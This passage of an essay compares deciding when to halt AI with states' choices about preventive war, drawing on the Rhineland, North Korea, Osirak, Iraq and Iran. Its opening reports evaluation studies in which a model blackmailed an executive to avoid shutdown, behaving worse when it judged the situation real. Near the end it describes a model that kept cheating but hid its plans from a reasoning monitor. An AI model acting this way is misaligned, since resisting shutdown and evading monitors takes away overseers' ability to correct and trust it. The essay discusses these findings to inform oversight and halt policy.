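Tests are supposed to shorten these delays by finding a problem before it causes an incident. They work less well if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it thought it was in a test.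 Over five runs, a tester would have a 98% chance of seeing blackmail at least once at the first rate and a 29% chance at the second.

That comparison sorts runs by what the model wrote, and the two groups may differ in other ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) showed that awareness of being evaluated itself made a difference, with models covertly misbehaving less often when they were more aware and more often when they were less aware.

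Models can also tell tests from real use fairly well. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best model it studied, given one transcript of each kind, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are unlikely to be worse at this.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is not necessarily hiding a plan. It might treat an implausible scenario as fiction, as a person might. Either way, the test can miss a dangerous system, and this will happen more often as models get better at recognising tests. Measurements of ability like METR's are probably less distorted than tests of whether a model misbehaves, because researchers have got models to hold back on ability tests mainly in artificial set-ups.

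### What would show that the window is real

The leaders of declining states whom Van Evera studied were often wrong about their windows of opportunity, and someone who fears AI could make the same mistake when looking at rising test scores. The scores show that AI is gaining ability, but a window exists only if AI is also getting harder to halt.

Developers could measure that directly with drills, timing how long it takes to stop every copy of a system, cut off its access and confirm that nothing is still running. If the time grew from one generation of models to the next, or if some copies kept running, the window would be real and closing. So far the evidence points the other way, because the systems apparently didn't resist when OpenAI paused them in July and September. That suggests humans can still halt AI today, but it doesn't show how long they will be able to.

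They could test detection in the same way, by planting staged misconduct among an agent's ordinary actions and recording how much of it monitors catch and how quickly. They should then compare the delay with the current doubling time. Humans are keeping up if noticing takes a few days and ability doubles every four months, but not if noticing still takes three months while the doubling time falls to two months.

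OpenAI could also track growth on ordinary work by repeating its measurements on a fixed set of long tasks, so that changes in what staff hand over don't affect the result. A steady rise on the four-to-eight-hour tasks, especially those that need judgement, would be much better evidence of a shift in power than another record on a test with checkable answers. If scores on these tasks levelled off while test scores kept rising, Naam would look right and the case for hurrying would weaken.

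METR's finding would carry more weight if it held at OpenAI and Google, and if readers could see the evidence. Forecasters who all move their dates after one redacted report are not giving independent opinions. thezvi complains that many of them were reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Van Evera would distrust such sudden shared alarm, even if it turned out to be justified.

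Companies have much less excuse for withholding the results of shutdown drills than for withholding data on how they speed up research. Competitors could use the research data, but they would learn almost nothing from the drill results about how to build a better model.

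## Declining states that acted too late

Governments could learn from better tests and shutdown drills that their window is closing, but governments have often believed this and still not acted. Britain and France watched Germany rearm in the 1930s, and the United States watched North Korea work towards a nuclear bomb in the 1990s.

### Whether states jump through windows

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states actually go to war when they have a temporary military advantage. *Case Study of Lebow Rational Deterrence* (2012), an anonymous and not very careful essay, outlines his answer. Lebow objected to the idea that relative military advantage decides whether a state goes to war. He thought leaders also cared about the total loss of lives and money, and did not want to be responsible for it. The greater the expected losses, the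 less it helps to know that the enemy would suffer more.

Two of his cases are Germany, which was stronger than Russia from 1905 to 1914 but held back, and the United States, which did not use its nuclear lead over the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. The German case is awkward for him because Germany did go to war in 1914, partly out of fear of Russia. But its best chance had come in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, and Germany fought on worse terms in 1914.

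Van Evera also tests window theory on the early Cold War, along with Japan in 1940–41 and Germany from 1933 to 1945. He and Lebow could both be right, since a window may make leaders think seriously about war even if most of them never start one.

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow later examined wars since 1648 and found that great and rising powers fought much more often for standing than for security. He found no support for power transition theory, which expects war when a rising state catches up with a dominant one. But a list of wars leaves out the cases where leaders had a window and didn't go to war, and deciding what a war was mainly about takes a lot of judgement.

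The kind of government may matter too. Randall Schweller concluded in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war but that no democracy had ever started one. Levy thinks the claim about democracies is too strong, though he finds it plausible that they are more constrained. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought Americans would support bold action only if they were very angry or very frightened, and that a sudden rise in a rival's capability would not frighten them enough. If Brodie was right, few voters will support a halt because of a jump in AI test scores, though many might after an attack with visible victims.

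### Germany's steps, 1933 to 1939

The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned conscription and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region along the French and Belgian borders. Hitler came to power in January 1933 and broke these rules one at a time.

| Date | What Germany did | What Britain and France did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1933 | Left the League of Nations and the disarmament talks | Britain began planning to rearm |
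| March 1935 | Brought back conscription | Protested; in June, Britain agreed to a German navy 35% the size of its own |
| March 1936 | Sent troops into the Rhineland | Protested; Britain agreed to military talks with France |
| March 1938 | Annexed Austria | Protested |
| September 1938 | Demanded the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia | Agreed at Munich |
| March 1939 | Occupied the rest of the Czech lands | Promised to defend Poland |
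| September 1939 | Invaded Poland | Declared war |

An example shows how a series of small steps can succeed against a stronger opponent. Suppose that Germany may take four steps, that Britain and France would lose 4 from each, and that they would lose 10 in a war over the first step but prevent all four. No single step justifies the war, but the four losses add up to 16. Fighting over the first step is worthwhile only if 4 + 12p is greater than 10, where p is the chance that Germany will take the other three, so p must be above 50%. By the fourth step, a war could prevent a loss of only 4, so fighting looks even less worthwhile unless leaders expect a fifth.

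The decision therefore depends on what leaders think the rival wants. In 1935 many people in Britain still thought Hitler wanted equality with other powers, which seemed a reasonable aim.

### The Rhineland, March 1936

On 7 March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *German Occupation Rhineland* (1955), about 35,000 men had arrived by 9 March, the equivalent of two divisions. Only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. The U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's *Rhineland Occupation*, a guide to sources, quotes Hitler as later saying, "The fact was, I only had four brigades."

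The French believed they faced far more German troops, 265,000 according to the same guide, which is more than seven times the Naval Institute's figure. A newspaper report of 14 March, *Strong Forces*, put the number above 200,000. These figures had some basis, because Germany turned the armed police already in the zone into four infantry divisions on the day of the march.

Estimates of German strength depended heavily on whether they included police and other uniformed men. A French general, in an article from the period republished as *The French Army in 1936* (2018), estimated that Germany had 29 divisions and about 480,000 soldiers at the end of 1935. He added 550,000 men in the police, the SS and similar forces, and 200,000 in the Labour Service. On that count Germany had over 1.2 million men, but only two in five belonged to the army's divisions.

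France had a large army at home but no mobile force ready to cross the border. It planned to call up reservists and fight from fortifications, and its generals told ministers that serious action would require mobilisation. The ministers, in a caretaker government seven weeks from an election, therefore had to choose between a protest and a mobilisation that looked like the start of another world war.

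The British were more worried about German bombers than about the German army, and few wanted to fight over Germany's own territory. But *Strong Forces* quotes a diplomatic correspondent who had heard that the cabinet would split "from top to bottom" if Britain refused to stand by France and Belgium. Levy also reports the political scientist Scott Silverstone's argument that leaders feared even a successful war would lack legitimacy at home and leave an unstable peace. Levy finds this argument important but wants more evidence for it.

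France and Britain had agreed on a trigger in advance. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain and Italy promised to help France immediately if Germany flagrantly broke the rules on the Rhineland. But each guarantor first had to be satisfied that the breach was an act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary, and Britain saw no need for immediate action. France took the matter to the League of Nations, whose council declared Germany in breach on 19 March 1936 and imposed no penalty. A threshold for AI would fail in the same way if a company or government could decide, after the threshold was crossed, whether the breach was serious enough to act on.

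Historians disagree about whether Germany would have backed down if France had acted. Watt's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, written twenty years after the event, says the troops were to withdraw if France acted, and that Hitler lost his nerve on 5 March and talked of postponing or cancelling the operation. *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, written some sixty years after, calls the withdrawal order a legend and finds that the generals had wanted the operation since late 1933. The later study is probably the better guide to the orders, since it set out to check them. It does not settle what Hitler would have done, because he could still have ordered a retreat once French troops appeared.

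### Wishful thinking or buying time

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders mostly did not expect to keep the peace by satisfying Hitler's grievances, contrary to the traditional view that they naïvely hoped to do so. The paper defines appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. A government might do this to settle a rival's grievances for good, to calm a lesser threat while it deals with a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find allies.

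"Wishful Thinking or Buying Time? The Logic of British Appeasement in the 1930s" argues that Britain was mainly buying time. British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight eventually. They believed that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis, and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. If so, they thought they were already in a window of vulnerability and would be stronger once it passed, not that they were letting a window close. Under window theory, a government in that position should wait.

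Hitler's opponents may have misjudged the military balance. According to HistoryNet's review of a book by the historian Joseph Maiolo, bad intelligence led them to overestimate the military machine he was building. Exaggerated fear of a rival can lead a state to attack rashly if it overrates the rival's future strength, but it can also cause paralysis if the state overrates the rival's present strength and concludes that it is too late to act.

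In the earlier two-period example, fighting at once is better than the best available peace only if humans' chance of winning is above 0.75. If the true chance were 0.9 but leaders estimated it at 0.7, they would choose peace and end up 0.3 worse off than if they had fought. Someone who wrongly believed that AI had already escaped human control would also underestimate humans' chances, and would give up on a halt that could still work.

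*On Appeasement*, a blog review of the historian Tim Bouverie's book, reports his view that Britain did not appease Germany to gain time and that people invented this defence afterwards. Germany out-armed Britain in 1938–39, and Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, saw appeasement as permanent and was reluctant to speed up rearmament even after Munich. The reviewer finds the claim too thinly argued, since Bouverie spends only a few paragraphs on it.

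*When states appease* argues that Chamberlain also had strong partisan and electoral incentives to spend money domestically, and that appeasement was a way to reconcile these with the need for security. This fits either reading, because a leader can want time to rearm and still not want to pay for rearmament.

A government's actions during a delay are better evidence than its statements about it. By 1940 Britain had many more modern fighters than at the time of Munich and a working chain of radar stations, which mattered greatly that summer. But a delay helps only the side that improves faster during it, and Germany also used the time, gaining Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories.

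Rearmament also gave Hitler a reason to hurry. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that other countries would have caught up. Britain's plan to close its window of vulnerability had given Germany a temporary window of opportunity.

Developers who keep building stronger systems while they work on safety are also trying to gain time. This is a good plan if their ability to understand and stop the systems improves faster than the systems' ability to evade them. It has the same weakness as Britain's, because an AI system with its own aims would have a reason to act before better controls arrived if it knew they were coming.

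### North Korea, 1994 to 2006

North Korea was never going to overtake the United States. Levy treats such cases as limited shifts in power, which are most likely to provoke a strike when the rival is about to cross an important military threshold, above all the nuclear threshold.

In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Pentagon planned a strike on the site and was confident of destroying the reactor. It was much less confident about how North Korea would respond, because the North had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul. American intelligence also thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for a bomb or two, and a strike could easily have missed it.

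Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that military leaders gave President Clinton an estimate in May of what a war would involve. They estimated 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, in addition to civilian and North Korean casualties, and a cost of more than $61 billion. The estimate was for a full war, which a strike might or might not have started.

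Suppose a strike had a one-in-three chance of starting such a war, and that a later war against a nuclear-armed North Korea would be four times as bad. The strike would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the later war by more than about eight percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from a strike that might have missed some of the plutonium and left a hostile government free to start again elsewhere.

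In June, while Clinton's advisers were discussing whether to send more troops, former president Jimmy Carter met Kim Il Sung in Pyongyang and announced that North Korea would freeze its programme. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea would stop and eventually dismantle its plutonium reactors in return for two reactors less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the new reactors were running.

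The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. North Korea never finished two much larger reactors, which could have supplied many more bombs. But the reactors it had been promised fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly began working on uranium, the other route to a bomb. In October 2002 the United States accused it of doing so, and the agreement collapsed.

After that, North Korea moved in steps, much as Germany had. It expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, extracted the plutonium from the old fuel and announced that it had nuclear weapons. It tested one on 9 October 2006. The United States was fighting in Iraq for most of that time, and no single step seemed worth a second war.

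The 1994 agreement with North Korea did more than its reputation suggests, delaying the bomb by years at little cost. One could call 1994 the last good chance to stop the program, but the clearer failure came afterwards, when the United States and its partners fell behind on building the reactors they had promised and had no plan for what to do if the freeze ended. A pause in AI development could fail the same way if governments treated it as the solution and did little while it lasted.

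### Why leaders wait, and whether the reasons apply to AI

The political scientist David Edelstein offers a general explanation in *Over the Horizon* (2017). Leaders of a rising state usually look far ahead, while leaders of an established state often look only a few years ahead. Over those years, the established state can gain from trading with the rising state or getting its help against more immediate threats. Its leaders don't know what the rising state will want in twenty years, and confronting it now would do harm that might turn out to be unnecessary, so they have a reason to wait.

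Suppose a state can accept a loss of 10 now to prevent a loss of 30 in ten years. Leaders who discount the future by 3% a year value the future loss at about 22 today, so they act. Leaders with shorter time horizons, who discount it by 15% a year, value it at 7.4, so they wait. If the loss were only two years away, they would value it at almost 23 and should act.

Leaders' focus on the short term may do less harm with AI than it did with Germany, if the danger is close. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double twelve times in a four-year term, and a president who puts off a decision might still be in office for the consequences. If human-level AI arrives around 2050, as slower forecasts predict, leaders will be as tempted as ever to leave the problem to a successor.

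Doubt about the riser's intentions applies to AI too. Hitler had set out his aims in a published book, and governments still disagreed about how seriously to take it. An AI system has no such record and may not have aims at all. But engineers can run a system thousands of times in different situations and study its internal workings, which nobody could do with Hitler. This should help, even though models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

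AI models also usually improve in small steps. Governments could forbid the next model without a war, but they lack a reason to object to one that is only somewhat better than a model they already accepted.

Fear of retaliation was the main thing that held back the United States in 1994. A company that stops a training run faces no retaliation, so leaders who dread responsibility for a war should find a pause much easier to order than an attack. That may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic could pause work several times in 2026. This advantage will shrink as people come to depend on AI systems.

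The benefits of dealing with a rising power give a state a reason to delay acting against it, and these benefits are much larger with AI. The United States got almost nothing from North Korea apart from the freeze. AI companies earn their revenue from the systems they would have to stop, and millions of people use those systems at work. Edelstein's theory would predict a long period of cooperation in which almost everyone was better off each year and few people wanted to raise the question of a halt.

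In March 1936, France had no option between a protest and mobilisation, and its army could not improvise a small mobile force. Governments need not face the same problem with AI. Milder measures are available, but governments have to prepare them in advance.

### Whether earlier action would have worked

Calling a decision "too late" assumes that an earlier one would have worked. Jeffrey Record, who has written several books on American strategy, notes that no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than the appeasement of Hitler. Presidents have repeatedly cited it as a reason to use force early. According to a review in The American Conservative, Silverstone's *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq* challenges the belief behind this reasoning, that the Second World War was avoidable.

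French troops could probably have pushed the Germans out of the Rhineland in March 1936, but it is much less clear what they would have done next. France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 to force it to pay reparations. The occupation angered Britain, united Germans against France and ended in withdrawal two years later. A second occupation might have brought Hitler down, or it might have made him more popular and left Germany to rearm a few years later, with Britain less willing to help France.

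The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Munich is well known because a terrible war followed. Few people say Britain missed a chance by not fighting the United States in the 1890s, because the two countries stayed at peace.

If something goes badly wrong with AI, people will make the same judgement, and some will say that the six-month pause proposed in March 2023 would have prevented it. To show that, they would need to explain what researchers could have learned in those six months from the much weaker systems of the time, and why developers would not have caught up afterwards.

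## Declining states that acted too early

Other governments have struck early, and some ended up worse off than if they had waited. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 chose wars that they lost. Attacks on weapons programmes have harmed the attackers far less, but some may have led to the hidden, determined programme that the attackers feared.

### Germany, 1914

German generals feared the Russian army. In the summer of 1914 Russia adopted a "Great Programme" that would add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways towards the German border. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its troops, and then turn east. By 1917 Russia might assemble its troops almost as fast as Germany, in which case the plan would no longer work.

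Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to fight before then. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote after the war that Moltke had told him that spring that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a chance. In July Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Levy notes that German leaders wanted a war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which would put the blame on Russia.

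The generals were right that the Russian army was mobilizing faster. It invaded East Prussia in mid-August, sooner than they expected. But they overrated what it could do, and a smaller German force destroyed much of the invading army within two weeks. In 1917, the year they had feared, Russia had a revolution and its army fell apart. The war largely caused that collapse, so it is weak evidence of how strong Russia would have been at peace. Germany's attack through Belgium had brought in Britain, and its submarine campaign later brought in the United States, so Germany still lost the war, and about two million of its soldiers died.

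Germany would probably have done better to wait. In 1913 it made about as much steel as Britain, France and Russia combined, and Russia's growth mainly threatened one war plan. Germany could have defended its borders instead, and defending soon proved much easier than attacking in the west.

Historians disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia explains the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe, while others think they expected Russia to back down, or that several governments share the responsibility. Levy cannot think of any war that the preventive motive was enough to cause on its own. The case is therefore better evidence that fear of decline makes leaders reckless than that it caused the war.

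### Japan, 1941

By late 1941, Japan's navy was losing ground to the American navy and the country was running out of oil. In July 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the US Navy by more than two-thirds. Japan's fleet was about 70% as strong as the American fleet in late 1941, and its planners expected that to fall to about 30% by 1944. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and oil shipments stopped. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last roughly two years, or less in a war. Each month of talks used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed.

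In September the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation and might die during it. Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence uses almost the same comparison. But Japan could have regained its oil by withdrawing from Indochina and China, an option that Nagano left out and the army refused to consider.

Japanese planners forecast the naval balance accurately, so their window was real. They still should not have acted, because Japan had little chance of winning even in 1941. They hoped the Americans would tire of fighting and accept a settlement, but the attack on Pearl Harbor made that much less likely. A government research institute had simulated a long war that summer and concluded that Japan would lose. Hideki Tojo, the army minister who soon became prime minister, dismissed this as a desk exercise. The war killed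 around three million Japanese people and ended in Japan's surrender.

Levy cites the political scientist Dale Copeland's view that this was a preventive war, driven by expected economic and military decline. He considers it unusual, because weaker states rarely attack stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead. Some historians put more weight on the army's commitment to its war in China, without which there would have been no embargo.

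### Osirak, 1981

In the late 1970s France was building Iraq a research reactor at Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make. The last column assumes 5 kg per bomb, the least that a sophisticated design would use.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make one bomb's worth |
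|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | Not given | 10 to 30 years |

Israel had the highest estimate and the most to lose. Saddam Hussein had also given it good reason to worry. In 1975 he publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one.

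On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes. It was not yet running, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to strike before it was, because bombing a working reactor could spread radiation over Baghdad. He also faced an election three weeks later and doubted that his opponent would order the raid, so Levy's point that leaders like to leave difficult decisions to their successors did not apply to him.

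Supporters of the raid say it kept Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter doubts this. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, inspectors would have visited up to every two weeks, and France could have cut off the fuel if anyone had noticed the diversion. France also wanted to switch to a fuel less suited to making plutonium. But Roger Richter, a former inspector, argued that Iraq could have diverted plutonium between visits, or kept inspectors out on some pretext, as it did for a few months in 1980.

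The raid's effect on Iraq's later programme is also disputed. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. The claim that there was no earlier programme is hard to reconcile with the 1979 order, although the order does not show that a working programme existed. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only a war it had provoked stopped it.

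Whether a raid lowers the chance of a secret bomb depends on how well inspections would have worked without it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a government will try to build a bomb within ten years, that inspectors would notice 80% of attempts in time to stop them, and that the rest would succeed. The chance of a secret bomb is then 8%. Suppose a raid raises the chance of an attempt to 70%, drives it underground so that inspectors notice only 30%, and halves the chance that an unnoticed attempt succeeds. The chance of a secret bomb rises to about 25%. But if inspectors would have noticed only 20% of attempts without the raid, the chance would have been 32%, and the raid lowers it. With these numbers, the raid makes a secret bomb more likely if inspectors would otherwise have caught more than about 39% of attempts.

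### Iraq, 2003

In 2003 the United States attacked Iraq over a weapons programme that no longer existed. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain how this can happen. In their model the weaker state decides whether to arm, whereas Fearon's and Powell's models take the shift in power as given. If the stronger state could see the weaker one arming, and expected the new weapons to leave it worse off than a war would, it would attack before they were ready. The weaker state would know this and not arm, so there would be no war.

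The result changes when the stronger state cannot be sure whether the weaker one is arming. The weaker state may then hope to arm unnoticed, and the stronger one may attack on suspicion. Some of those attacks will hit a country that is not arming. Such mistakes are more likely when leaders expect the war to do their side little harm, because they then need less evidence to attack.

American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. UN inspectors returned the next month and made about 700 visits. In March 2003, two weeks before the American-led invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

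The weight that report deserved depended on how likely the inspectors were to find a real programme. Suppose war is worthwhile only if the chance of a programme is above 25%, and leaders initially put it at 30%. If inspectors would find a real programme 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 11%, and leaders should wait. If they would find one only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26%, and the war goes ahead. Many American officials held something like the second view of the inspectors, partly because Iraq had hidden so much of its work before 1991.

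After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. They also found that he had been vague about his weapons so that Iran would fear them. His vagueness made him look guilty to the United States. More than 4,000 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the years of violence that followed.

### Iran since June 2025

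Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, though it had more enriched uranium than any other country without nuclear weapons had ever held. The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged nearly all of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump said the programme was "obliterated". But The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that it is unclear what happened to more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. That uranium might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months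 into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

By bombing Iran in June 2025, the attackers gave up the chance to have a plant at Isfahan inspected. Iran had declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

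Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. An interim deal with the United States in June 2026 was supposed to bring them back, but AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Iran would agree only after a final settlement. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Iran also wants the American military threat lifted first. Israel and the United States had attacked Iran again in February 2026, partly over the nuclear programme.

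There is also evidence that the strikes worked. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. That suggests a delay of at least 16 months so far. It is weaker evidence about any site that nobody outside Iran has found. Grossi also says he cannot confirm that Iran's nuclear work is peaceful.

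It is too early to say whether waiting would have been better. The strikes destroyed most of Iran's known capacity, but they also caused the rest of the world to lose track of the uranium. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) quotes Iran's nuclear chief saying that Iran built its underground sites because of the threat of attack. He has an obvious reason to say so, but Iraq's behaviour after 1981 makes his claim believable.

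### Strikes that the United States declined

Fuhrmann surveys cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. The two most important decisions not to attack came while the United States was much stronger than its rival.

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some officers and public figures wanted to use that advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. The CIA thought a Soviet test most likely in 1953, but it came in August 1949, so the window closed years earlier than expected. Some people still wanted to strike. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, said he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week, and the air force suspended him.

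The government had military as well as moral reasons to refuse a preventive war. A 1949 study of the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities estimated that it would cut Soviet industry by 30–40%, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. In April 1950 a policy paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war and called for a large military build-up instead. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by 1954 and might then be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. The forecast of the stockpile was fairly good, since later estimates put the 1954 figure at about 150, but the Soviet Union never launched such an attack.

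China's programme alarmed President Kennedy even more. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a few Chinese bombs would change little, because China would still fear American retaliation, and that a strike would delay the programme by only a few years. That September, President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe these events from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

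China tested a nuclear bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium and doubted that it would be ready before the end of the year. The bomb used uranium from a different plant, so an attack on the suspected plutonium reactor would have missed its material. Within eight years Nixon visited Beijing, and China became a useful partner against the Soviet Union.

These cases suggest that it is easier to forecast a rising rival's capability than how the rival will use it. The United States could also rely on deterrence, because both rivals had cities it could threaten. Deterrence may not work on an AI system with aims of its own, so humans have less reason than Truman or Johnson had to be relaxed about being overtaken.

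### Which mistakes could recur with AI

Leaders who expected the worst often chose the highest available estimate of the threat. People could do the same with AI by picking the shortest doubling time and the lowest danger threshold. Whether this is a mistake depends on how harmful the response would be. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty. Under the C/K rule, acting on a 1% chance makes sense only if the danger is at least 100 times worse than the response. A three-month pause in training might well meet that condition, but a war over another country's data centres almost certainly would not.

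Leaders also expected attacking to be easier than it was. *The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) suggests one reason. Once people think a war is coming, they stop weighing the options, concentrate on carrying out the plan, and become overconfident. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* applied this kind of research to a possible attack on Iran, years before one took place. A government that has decided to shut down AI projects might similarly stop asking how many copies of a model exist and who else could train one.

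Military timetables led leaders to treat uncertain windows as deadlines. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly hoped that Britain would stay neutral and asked Moltke to send the whole army east, against Russia alone. Moltke told him that nobody could improvise such a deployment. In March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector said his work would take months, but about 200,000 troops were already waiting near Iraq, and their commanders did not want to fight through the summer. An AI halt would be less complex than a military deployment, but officials would face similar pressures and might rush because a company was about to release a model or an election was coming.

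The mistake most likely to recur is driving dangerous work into secrecy. If a government closes a company's data centres, researchers may join a secret project, or someone may take the model's weights with them. Weights are much easier to hide than 400 kg of uranium because they fit on a few hard drives. Officials should therefore locate every copy before they announce a shutdown. Inspectors never had a chance to do something similar at Isfahan. Companies would also be less willing to report dangerous test results if they expected every report to lead to a long halt.

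AI systems can also learn to hide their plans. Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, penalized a model during training whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down, so the monitor no longer caught it. A model can learn this without any long-term aim, as long as training rewards whatever the monitor misses.

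The nuclear cases also give some support for acting early. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, argues that an attack is most likely to discourage a country that has barely begun, because rebuilding looks too expensive. A country that already knows how to make its own nuclear material can rebuild quickly and has more reason to want a deterrent. If AI is similar, a halt would work best before many companies and countries could train the most capable systems. But by that measure it may already be late, since researchers would keep most of what they know.

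### Dangers that never happened

It is hard to judge whether an early action was a mistake, because no one can observe the harm it may have prevented. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. A few years later the Islamic State controlled that area. The raid may have prevented a disaster, but few people think of it when they discuss preventive strikes, because no disaster occurred.

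Truman's decision not to attack the Soviet Union looks wise because no nuclear war followed, but one good outcome doesn't show that the odds were good. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 very nearly led to nuclear war. If it had, survivors might have blamed Truman as people now blame Chamberlain.

People who halt an AI system have an advantage over declining states, because they could lock away the system's weights instead of deleting them, then test it under tight controls to find out how dangerous it was. The tests could miss abilities that the system hides, and someone might steal the stored weights. But if a few halted systems turned out to be dangerous, people would have a much better reason to accept the next halt, and if none did, regulators would have a reason to raise their thresholds.
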